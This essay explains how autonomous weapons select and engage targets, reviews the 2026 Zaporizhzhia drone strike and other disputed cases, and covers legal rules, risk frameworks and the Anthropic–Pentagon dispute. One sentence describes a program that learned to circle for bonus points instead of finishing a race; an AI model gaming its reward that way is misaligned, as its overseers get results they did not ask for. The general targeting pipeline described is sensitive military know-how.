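# Autonomous weapons: how their harms differ from other AI risks

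## What an autonomous weapon is and how it finds a target

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and attack objects or people without further human input. Some are decades old and contain no artificial intelligence. Others run small image-recognition programs on computers that any hobbyist can buy. Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years. Writers on AI risk often list these weapons beside different dangers, such as chatbots that help criminals or systems that escape their operators' control. Whether they belong on the same list depends on what the machine does in an attack and what a person still does. A strike in Ukraine in the summer of 2026 is one of the few cases in which outsiders know something about both.

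On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. None of the drones was transmitting radio signals. The Hindustan Times reported in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* that software on one of them picked an object to hit during the approach, most likely the station's propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a nearby building, hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

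The public knows about the software from Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators, whom the New York Times interviewed for an investigation published on 24 August. They found, according to Meduza's summary of the *NYT* investigation (2026), that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. The drones also contained Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robotics. The modules had no encryption, so the specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the program had learned to recognise and attack.

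Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. A missing antenna rules out a pilot who steers by radio, though not one who steers through a fibre-optic cable trailing behind the drone. As the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita pointed out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI*, a drone with no pilot might just be flying a fixed route to stored coordinates. The minicomputer shows only that the drone had enough computing power to recognise images. The code is the strongest evidence, but everyone depends on the Ukrainian specialists who read it to know what it contains. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode (in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita), but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented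 case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this depended on the findings holding up. That caution seems about right, because the Ukrainian reading is the most likely one but rests on one side's forensic work.

### "Select" and "engage"

The two definitions that most people in the debate use are close to each other. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives its version in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025): weapon systems that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses the same pair of verbs: it covers any system that, after activation, needs nothing more from its operator in order to "select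 and engage targets". (On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews from then on, so the American text is not fixed.)

The ICRC uses "engage" to mean applying force, such as by firing, detonating, or crashing into something. Following an object with a camera does not count as engaging it.

When a weapon "selects" a target, a person has always made part of the choice by deciding in advance what category of thing it should attack. The ICRC calls the description of that category a target profile. It might be the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction. The weapon's sensors measure the surroundings, and when a measurement fits the profile, the weapon applies force. The ICRC (2026) says the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or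 exactly when or where. When the press and the officers in Zaporizhzhia say that these drones "choose" or "decide", they are using shorthand for this matching.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a borderline case. Its operators chose a fairly small place to attack. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only refined the aim, but if the target was a propane tank at the station, the software selected it. The ICRC's criterion favours the second reading, because the drone dived when a camera image matched a general profile, and a propane tank across the road could also have triggered it. Still, the operators left the software far less choice than if they had told it to search a whole district. The definition only classifies a weapon as autonomous or not, whereas the amount that people leave to the machine varies with the size of the search area, the time allowed and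 the breadth of the target category. States dispute how much the law permits people to leave to the machine.

### From launch to impact

An attack by a camera-guided drone of this kind has five steps. The outline below is based on the Ukrainian findings and standard computer vision methods; the details of the Russian design are not public.

Before take-off, an operator loads a route and a destination, and the software already contains the category of object to look for. With no radio link, the operator cannot change any of these after take-off.

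The drone has to know where it is during flight. Both armies jam radio signals heavily, so satellite positioning is often unreliable near the front. The drone therefore photographs the ground beneath it and compares the picture with stored images of the terrain. The software shifts one picture over the other to find the best match, calculates the drone's position from the shift and corrects its course. This technique is separate from target recognition and much older than current AI. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were using a version of it by the 1991 Gulf War.

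Near the destination, a second program called an object detector takes over. It is a neural network, a program made by adjusting millions of numerical settings until it labels example pictures correctly. For every camera frame, it returns a list of rectangles, each with a label ("tank", "truck") and a score between 0 and 1. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia software to the New York Times as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. Bondar writes in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian firms train compact models on small sets of pictures so that they run on cheap chips. The models' recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, or two in good conditions.

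In the step that most resembles a decision, the drone compares the score with a threshold set by the designer and attacks only if the score reaches it. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.83 triggers an attack and a score of 0.79 does not. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but strike more wrong ones, and no setting eliminates both errors. Attacking on the basis of one frame is also risky. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 in a minute of searching, so a detector that gave a false alarm on only one frame in a thousand would give about two in that minute. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring the same object to reach the threshold in several consecutive frames. The score measures only how closely part of the image resembles the training pictures of a category, so it can't show who is standing next to the object or whether attacking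 it is lawful.

In the last step, the drone dives. A tracking program keeps the rectangle on the object from frame to frame, and the flight controller steers to keep the rectangle in the middle of the picture. If it stays there all the way down, the drone hits the object. Keeping an object in view is a different task from avoiding a wall, and the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently failed at this stage. According to the published account, the software never selected the three people who died or the building beside them.

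An autonomous weapon doesn't need a camera or a neural network. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that entered service around 1990, works without either. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there with a receiver that detects radar signals. Each type of radar has a characteristic frequency and pulse pattern. When a signal matches one on the Harpy's stored list, the drone turns towards the source and dives into it with its warhead. The crew chose the area and the list of radars, but not the particular radar, which they may not have known was there. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon in the full sense, although an engineer can write out its target profile as a short set of rules. It is also fairly discriminating, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas a weapon that uses a camera must distinguish its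 target from everything else that reflects light.

### Cases near the line

A remotely piloted drone clearly falls outside the definition, because a pilot watches the video, picks the target and flies the drone into it. The pilot's distance from the drone doesn't matter, nor does whether the signal travels by radio or along a fibre-optic cable that the drone unrolls behind it.

Last-mile guidance is closer to full autonomy and is most often confused with it. A pilot flies the drone, finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores the appearance of the marked patch, looks for the best match in each new frame, and steers towards it for the final seconds of the flight. This lets the drone finish its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link, which typically happens just as the drone descends. Pilots hit far more often with this help. Ukraine's defence ministry tested such drones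 in September 2026 against a moving light armoured vehicle. According to the Hindustan Times, the software had to detect the vehicle and lock on from at least 500 metres away, then complete the strike without pilot input. The software does all the flying in that final stretch, but a person has already chosen the vehicle. For this reason, the ICRC excludes "locking on" to pre-defined targets from its definition, and Directive 3000.09 classes systems that engage only operator-selected targets as semi-autonomous weapons.

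A drone with last-mile guidance is not an autonomous weapon as long as it stays on the target a person chose. After Ukrainian drones struck aircraft at Russian air bases in 2025, Ukraine said they had used AI to find and hit their targets when they lost signal, according to a *Business Insider* story that the Institute for the Study of War reposted. If a pilot had already marked a bomber and the software kept steering the drone towards it, this was last-mile guidance. But if the software scored several parked aircraft and selected the one with the highest score, the drone became an autonomous weapon when it lost signal.

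A landmine meets the ICRC's definition. Its sensor is a pressure plate, its target profile is any weight above a certain amount, and the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, although its definition seems to cover them. This partly explains the confusion when some people call autonomous weapons a future danger and others say armies have used them for generations.

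Ships' automatic missile defences also qualify, at least in some modes. A radar detects an approaching object, a computer checks whether its speed and course match those of a missile, and a rapid-firing gun shoots at it. These steps are automated because a sailor would often be too slow. According to an ICRC paper hosted on the website Derechos, air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple software with fixed rules and no machine learning. An operator usually watches and can stop the firing, which makes the weapon safer, but it is still autonomous because the gun will fire unless somebody intervenes.

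Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for a person to approve. They are not autonomous weapons on the ICRC's definition, because a person approves each strike, however briefly that person looks. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine and the Guardian. The military disputes the description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A hurried officer approving a long list of names may exercise less judgement than the crew of a ship's gun, which is a reason not to treat the definition as a ranking of dangers.

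### What is in use

The weapons that are undisputedly autonomous are mostly defensive. Besides mines and ship defences, the ICRC counts active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at armoured vehicles, certain artillery munitions that search for vehicles as they fall, and some loitering munitions, the class that includes the Harpy. Armies generally aim these weapons at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and use most of them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many do not move, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception.

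CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes two forms of partial autonomy, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance, as routine in Ukraine. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It maintains that a human decides to use the technology.

The evidence on full autonomy looks contradictory because it comes from different dates. In April 2026, after President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cited CSIS for the view that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and engages targets by itself. But that view comes from a report published more than a year before the July strike. Its author, Bondar, discussed it in GZERO Media's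 *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* in March 2025. She had drawn on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who were better placed to describe what Ukraine was fielding than what Russia was. The AI Policy Podcast discusses her later finding that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat.

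The two findings are also compatible because the CSIS report defines autonomy more strictly, as the ability to accomplish goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that uses crude software to recognise propane tanks and dive at them lacks this ability. It is still an autonomous weapon under the ICRC and Pentagon definitions, which require only that a weapon select and engage a target.

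Other claims predate the July strike. The OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) records a June 2025 claim by Ukrainian intelligence that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, with the same Nvidia hardware, to search for and select targets in the Sumy region. Firstpost relays a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and coordinated with each other to decide when to strike. Autonomy in timing doesn't necessarily include selecting the target. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

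The boldest claim is about a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut, which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described to New Scientist in June 2026. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) summarises his account, in which a test about two years earlier used fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site Internetua, adds that the drones lost contact with their operators on entering the area, and that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. If this is true, autonomous drones killed people well before July 2026. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on one developer's recollection, and finding bodies in a battle zone does not show which weapon killed them. The date is also uncertain, since Sizov places the test during the Ukrainian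 counteroffensive, which around Bakhmut means the summer of 2023, about three years before Kokhanovskyi spoke to New Scientist rather than two.

The oldest of these disputes is about Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces of the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish firm STM, is a small quadcopter with a warhead. The panel wrote that the systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and many newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous drone. But the panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while selecting its own targets, and it produced no flight record or recovered software. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select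 and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The panel's report is fair evidence that people sent such drones to Libya, but weak evidence about whether the drones selected their own targets there.

### Why the degree of autonomy is hard to verify

These disputes are all hard to settle because a drone with last-mile guidance and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what a person did before the dive, and neither is visible from the ground or in a video of the impact.

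Hardware is a poor guide to whether a weapon is autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has found Nvidia Jetson modules in the V2U, in the S-71M cruise missile and in a version of the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. UNITED24 Media's report on the Shahed says only that investigators believe the module enables target recognition and guidance in the final approach, and the same board could be used for navigation alone. A missing radio link and the name people give the weapon are also unreliable evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* observes that "autonomous" is often a label for machines that follow a pre-programmed routine, and Ukrainian sources use the word interchangeably with "unmanned". Drone sellers have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and a legal reason to deny it after a death, and a country under attack has reason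 to publicise the autonomy of its enemy's weapons.

The remaining evidence is the code, which investigators rarely get because a drone that works as intended destroys its own computer when it explodes. If the computer survives, its contents show what the program could do, but proving what it did on a particular flight would also require a log of that flight. Software also changes faster than airframes. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American combat jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air, so an inspector examining such an aircraft on the ground could not be sure what software it would be running an hour later. The Hindustan Times points out that states that want a treaty to allow last-mile guidance but forbid weapons that select their own targets would have to enforce it largely with evidence from wreckage after a strike.

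Even that source of evidence may not last. Specialists could read the Zaporizhzhia module only because it was unencrypted. Ukrainian manufacturers already encrypt their drones' software to keep Russian engineers from copying it, and Russian manufacturers could do the same.

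## Harm as the intended result, and why that sets these weapons apart

When a hospital's diagnostic program or a bank's credit model hurts somebody, it has usually failed at its task, whereas an attack drone that kills the soldier its operators sent it to find has worked as intended. Much of AI safety work tries to make systems do what their users want, and it's not obvious how that work can help when the user wants to kill someone.

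A threat profile describes a danger so that people can compare it with others. It has eight dimensions: the source of the harm, the actor, the route, the victims, the capability needed, the speed, the possible extent and the available safeguards. The table compares two dangers that often appear on the same list.

| | Malware that a criminal writes with a chatbot | An army's autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
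| Source of harm | Misuse of a general tool | Intended use of a weapon |
| Actor | A criminal in hiding | Usually a state acting openly |
| Route | Code that spreads through networks | A warhead that hits a person or vehicle |
| Victims | Owners of vulnerable computers | Whoever matches the target profile, and people nearby |
| Capability needed | A large general-purpose model | A small image classifier and a cheap aircraft |
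| Speed | Minutes to months | Seconds from recognition to impact |
| Possible extent | Every machine with the same flaw | Depends on the number of drones and the size of their warheads |
| Available safeguards | The model's refusals, account bans, software patches, police | Military law and orders, export controls, jamming, treaties |

The top row needs explaining because writers on AI risk usually trace harm to one of four sources, and "intended use" is not among them. The first is malfunction, when a system fails at the task its maker set, as when a self-driving car doesn't detect a cyclist. The second is misuse, when a person does harm by using a system for a purpose its maker did not intend, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative. Third, a system can pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing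 game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race. Fourth, many uses that each do little harm can do a lot together. One employer's screening program turns away a few good applicants, but if every employer buys the same program, those applicants can't find work anywhere.

A drone that destroys an enemy tank fits none of the four sources of harm. It did not fail, the army used it as its maker intended, its designers meant it to hunt tanks, and a single strike is enough to kill the crew. To include this case, a classification has to either add intended use as a fifth source or define "misuse" much more broadly.

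Autonomous weapons are meant to do harm, which separates them from chatbots and credit models. But they have this property because they are weapons, and a remotely piloted drone has it just as much. Rifles are also meant to do harm, as is malware that an intelligence agency writes with an AI model.

### Four outcomes for one drone

Suppose an army has a small autonomous drone for use against people. It can recognise people carrying rifles and match a face to a stored photograph. Such a weapon is plausible. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier count that found, besides a few better-known models, at least 14 loitering munitions with specifications that suggest they can target individual people autonomously. Specifications are partly marketing, so the true number may be lower.

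In one outcome, the drone finds an enemy soldier on duty and kills him. The law of armed conflict generally allows this. His family's loss is as real as any other, but nobody broke a rule. The drone worked as intended, so an engineer could have prevented his death only by making the drone less effective.

Suppose a government loads a photograph of an exiled journalist into a drone, which correctly matches her face and kills her. This is murder, and better recognition software makes it easier. The killing is a misuse of the drone if the maker sold it for the battlefield, but not if the maker sold it to a secret police force for this purpose. Engineers could build in some limits, such as a fixed area outside which the drone won't arm itself or a tamper-proof record of every target. But the limits are meant to stop the buyer, and a government can order a version without them.

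The drone might also mistake a farmer with a long-handled hoe for a soldier with a rifle and dive at him. Better engineering, such as more training pictures, a sharper camera and a check over several frames, would prevent some of these deaths. But any usable threshold for identifying a target still produces some false alarms, so whoever set it accepted that some people like this farmer would die. Such deaths are therefore partly the result of a decision about acceptable error, even when they look like malfunctions.

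An enemy might slip altered software into the drone before launch and turn it on its owner's troops. The owner would see this as a security failure, which encryption and checks on the software's origin can prevent, but the drone would be doing exactly what the enemy intended. If an autonomous drone flies without a radio link, an attacker can't forge radio commands to it in flight, but the owner can't call it back either.

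Better engineering would save the farmer and the owner's troops but not the soldier, and it would make the journalist's murder more likely to succeed. All of these deaths could happen even if the drone had no goals of its own.

### When better weapons do more harm

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They think this is optimistic and that many weapons will fall short of it, but they assume it so that their conclusion doesn't depend on the weapons making errors.

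Even then, they argue, capable weapons let a government replace its soldiers, which lowers the political cost of starting a war. More capable weapons can replace more soldiers, so the danger grows with each improvement. Machine-learning engineers can't remove this danger by making the weapons more accurate, because accuracy helps make the replacement possible.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trace other harms to the replacement of soldiers with machines. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers see less of a war, and armies can hide crimes more easily. Governments that come to treat AI expertise as a military resource may also restrict publication, exports and cooperation between researchers. These harms result from many uses combined, not from any single lawful strike. They require only machines good enough to do a soldier's job, not AI that outperforms people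 in general. The size of these effects is much less clear. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue largely from historical parallels, such as cases where dominance in a military technology failed to bring stability, and no one has yet measured the effect for autonomous weapons.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, argues that early versions endanger people because they work badly, and later versions because they work well. He thinks the same holds for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the drone example, the farmer's death belongs mainly to the early period and the journalist's to the later one. Aguirre accepts that a weapon with good recognition could spare children and the wounded. But a commander could use the same ability to pick out an ethnic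 group, and Aguirre expects that selectiveness to ease the qualms that might otherwise hold people back from mass killing.

The strongest reply is that armies will fight anyway, so an autonomous weapon should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise have used. If the alternative to an accurate drone is an artillery barrage on the village where a tank is parked, the drone may save dozens of villagers, and the army that sends it risks none of its own soldiers. Some defenders go further and say that machines could obey the law better than frightened soldiers do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves call the aim of reducing casualties reasonable in isolation. The reply is also easier to support with evidence, because an investigator can in principle count the deaths from a strike, while nobody can count the wars that a government would not have started with human troops.

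I think the reply succeeds for a single strike, provided the accuracy is real, but a more accurate weapon could still cause more wrongful deaths in total if it is used more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes with a crude weapon and 20 per cent of them kill the wrong person. That is 20 wrongful deaths. If a better weapon is wrong only 5 per cent of the time but is so cheap and safe to use that the army carries out 1,000 strikes, 50 people die wrongfully. These figures are invented, but they show why defenders of accurate weapons must also assume that the number of strikes stays roughly the same. Accuracy also wouldn't protect the journalist, who would be the intended target.

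### Where risk classifications put them

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that combines 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Lethal autonomous weapons come under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", alongside malware and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The repository groups this category with other actions by malicious actors. "Malicious" fits a government that murders a journalist, but it is an odd description of a conscript who launches a drone at an invading tank.

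The compilers also assigned each risk to its single most relevant category, although the harms from autonomous weapons belong in several. The farmer's death would fit better under failures of AI systems, and the enemy's takeover under security vulnerabilities. Anyone who looks up autonomous weapons in only one category will therefore find the deliberate killing but may miss the accident.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of scientists wrote for governments, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It includes the ways such models might help someone build a biological weapon, but not a program that recognises only tanks or propane tanks, even if the drone carrying it could kill many people.

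Saeri and colleagues used the repository's 24 categories to ask which risks experts consider worst. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's answers, and may then revise their own. Experts rated the severity of risks within their expertise from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

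Weapons and cyberattacks ranked at or near the top on every relevant measure. The category's mean severity was 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. The experts estimated a 21 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies add no new protections (95 per cent confidence interval about 15 to 27.5). With practical, affordable protections, the estimate fell to 12 per cent. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent included this one, the largest share for any risk.

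We can learn little about autonomous weapons in particular from these numbers. An expert thinking only of a computer worm that costs $100 billion, or of an engineered virus, could have given the same answers, and the study offers no way to tell which threat an expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise what the panel believed and are not calibrated frequencies. The ranking shows, at most, that experts take deliberate harm with AI no less seriously than accidents.

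### Why civilian safeguards reach them poorly

The experts gave developers of general-purpose models some of the highest responsibility for reducing AI risks, alongside governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues find this reasonable because one large model can enable many kinds of harm, so developers can reduce several at once by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting the model file from theft. But an army that wants a tank-hunting drone can avoid all of these measures by training a compact detector on a small set of pictures, as Ukrainian firms do. The finished drone receives no written requests for a filter to block.

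Controls on components don't help much either. Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a commercial Nvidia module, the Jetson TX2, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile for stopping proliferation. They would rather governments regulate weapons research and military data directly. Rules based on model size can also miss these weapons. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but training a drone's image detector takes a tiny fraction of that.

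Most protections against misuse also assume that somebody more powerful can stop the user. For example, a company can close a fraudster's account and the police can arrest him. That assumption fails when a state uses an autonomous weapon, because the state owns the software, employs the engineers and commands the police. It may well also display the weapon openly at an arms fair.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Its rules on testing, documentation and human oversight therefore do not apply on the battlefield. European lawmakers exempted these systems because they held that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for lethal force. Because the exemption requires exclusive use,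 the Act does cover a face-recognition program that a company sells to both an army and a police force, though not the army's use of it. The Act also covers an army drone while the police are borrowing it.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Suppliers can still refuse to sell, and in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to keep a limit of this kind. It had been supplying the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and simulation among the uses. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, from The Vanguard USA, summarises a court petition that gives Anthropic's account of the talks. By that account, the department began using Claude in March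 2025 under a special usage policy and demanded the model for "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases the following account on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*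 (2026), Congress wrote the law behind this label to counter foreign sabotage, and no American company had publicly received the label before.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's frontier models are too unreliable, and that a weapon running on one would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not argue that such weapons are wrong in themselves. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. His objection would lose its force as the models improved, whereas better software would not answer the company's objection to mass surveillance, which rests on people's rights.

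The Pentagon argued partly on principle that private companies should not constrain military action. It also had a practical worry, which the Justice Department described to the court: Anthropic's limits left commanders unsure how they could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into the model itself, not only into its contracts, which gave this worry some support.

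Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader limits in a television interview on 20 November. As reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to the arms manufacturers who supply the department. That doesn't match the petition, in which only two restrictions remained. He may have been referring to the company's earlier or standard terms.

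The military's conduct complicates its case. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after the talks collapsed. This may mean that the risk was never urgent, or it may show how dependent the military had become on a supplier it could not direct.

Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth made the two designations under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court panel upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.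 The department may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still use the model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

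Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not keep AI models out of autonomous weapons. Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Anthropic can withhold its own model, but the Pentagon can buy one from a competitor that accepts "any lawful use". For a drone that only has to recognise a tank, the Pentagon doesn't need a frontier model.

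## Handing over the decision to kill

Anthropic wanted people to make the final decision to use force, and the Pentagon says they already do. An attack with an autonomous weapon involves several choices, though both sides speak of the decision to kill as one act. People make most of these choices before launch, when they choose the weapon, the area it may search, how long it may spend there and the class of target. Delegation, for these weapons, means leaving the machine to choose which particular target to attack and when.

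Diplomats in Geneva made much the same distinction in September 2026. On the last day of their session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his understanding of it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In his view, a weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack name only a class of targets and let the system determine which objects within it to attack, rather than picking out a group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation of vehicles.

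A strike can become unlawful because of something that happens after a person has made every choice except the one left to the machine, so the machine's share of the decision can matter even though it may sound small.

### Three legal rules and a bus

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

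All three rules bind people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, states that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who leaves the choice of target to software therefore keeps the legal duties that go with that choice.

Suppose a commander approves an attack at noon on army supply trucks in a zone outside a town. Her intelligence shows eight trucks and no civilians nearby, and she gives the drone two hours to carry out the attack. At 1.20 a bus with 40 passengers stops beside one of the trucks because the road ahead is blocked. Five minutes later the drone's camera finds that truck. The detector gives the truck a score of 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the drone dives at it.

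The software picked the right object. An army truck carrying shells is a military objective whether or not a bus stands next to it, so the attack passes the test of distinction. The problem is proportionality. At noon the commander expected to kill few civilians or none, but anyone who saw the drone's video at 1.25 would expect dozens of deaths to destroy one truck, which most military lawyers would call excessive. Whether or not the detector draws a second rectangle around the bus, no step in the program weighs the harm to the passengers against the value of destroying the truck.

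A pilot watching the video would have to break off the attack. This drone has no radio link, so nobody sees the danger. The commander could argue that the law judges her by what she knew at noon, and that her decision was reasonable then. A prosecutor could reply that she had to do everything feasible, and that she chose a weapon nobody could recall and a two-hour window beside a public road. The rules don't specify how long an approval stays valid. Much would depend on what she knew about the traffic.

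The commander could cut the risk to civilians sharply by shortening the window, without any improvement to the software. To take an invented rate, suppose civilian vehicles stop beside one of the trucks at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance of at least one such stop within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or 18 per cent for two hours and 2.5 per cent for fifteen minutes. Designers could also program the drone to hold off when it detects a bus. That would save these passengers, but it wouldn't protect civilians in situations the designers hadn't thought of, such as a family in a tent.

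The type of target also matters. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a different bus, a civilian one that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, but a bus or truck becomes one only through its use, which can change while the weapon is searching. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out attacks on civilian trucks that an army has borrowed. The restriction wouldn't protect the 40 passengers on the first bus, because a bus could also stop beside a tank.

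### In, on and out of the loop

People in this debate usually describe human control with three labels. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only after that person approves the target. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

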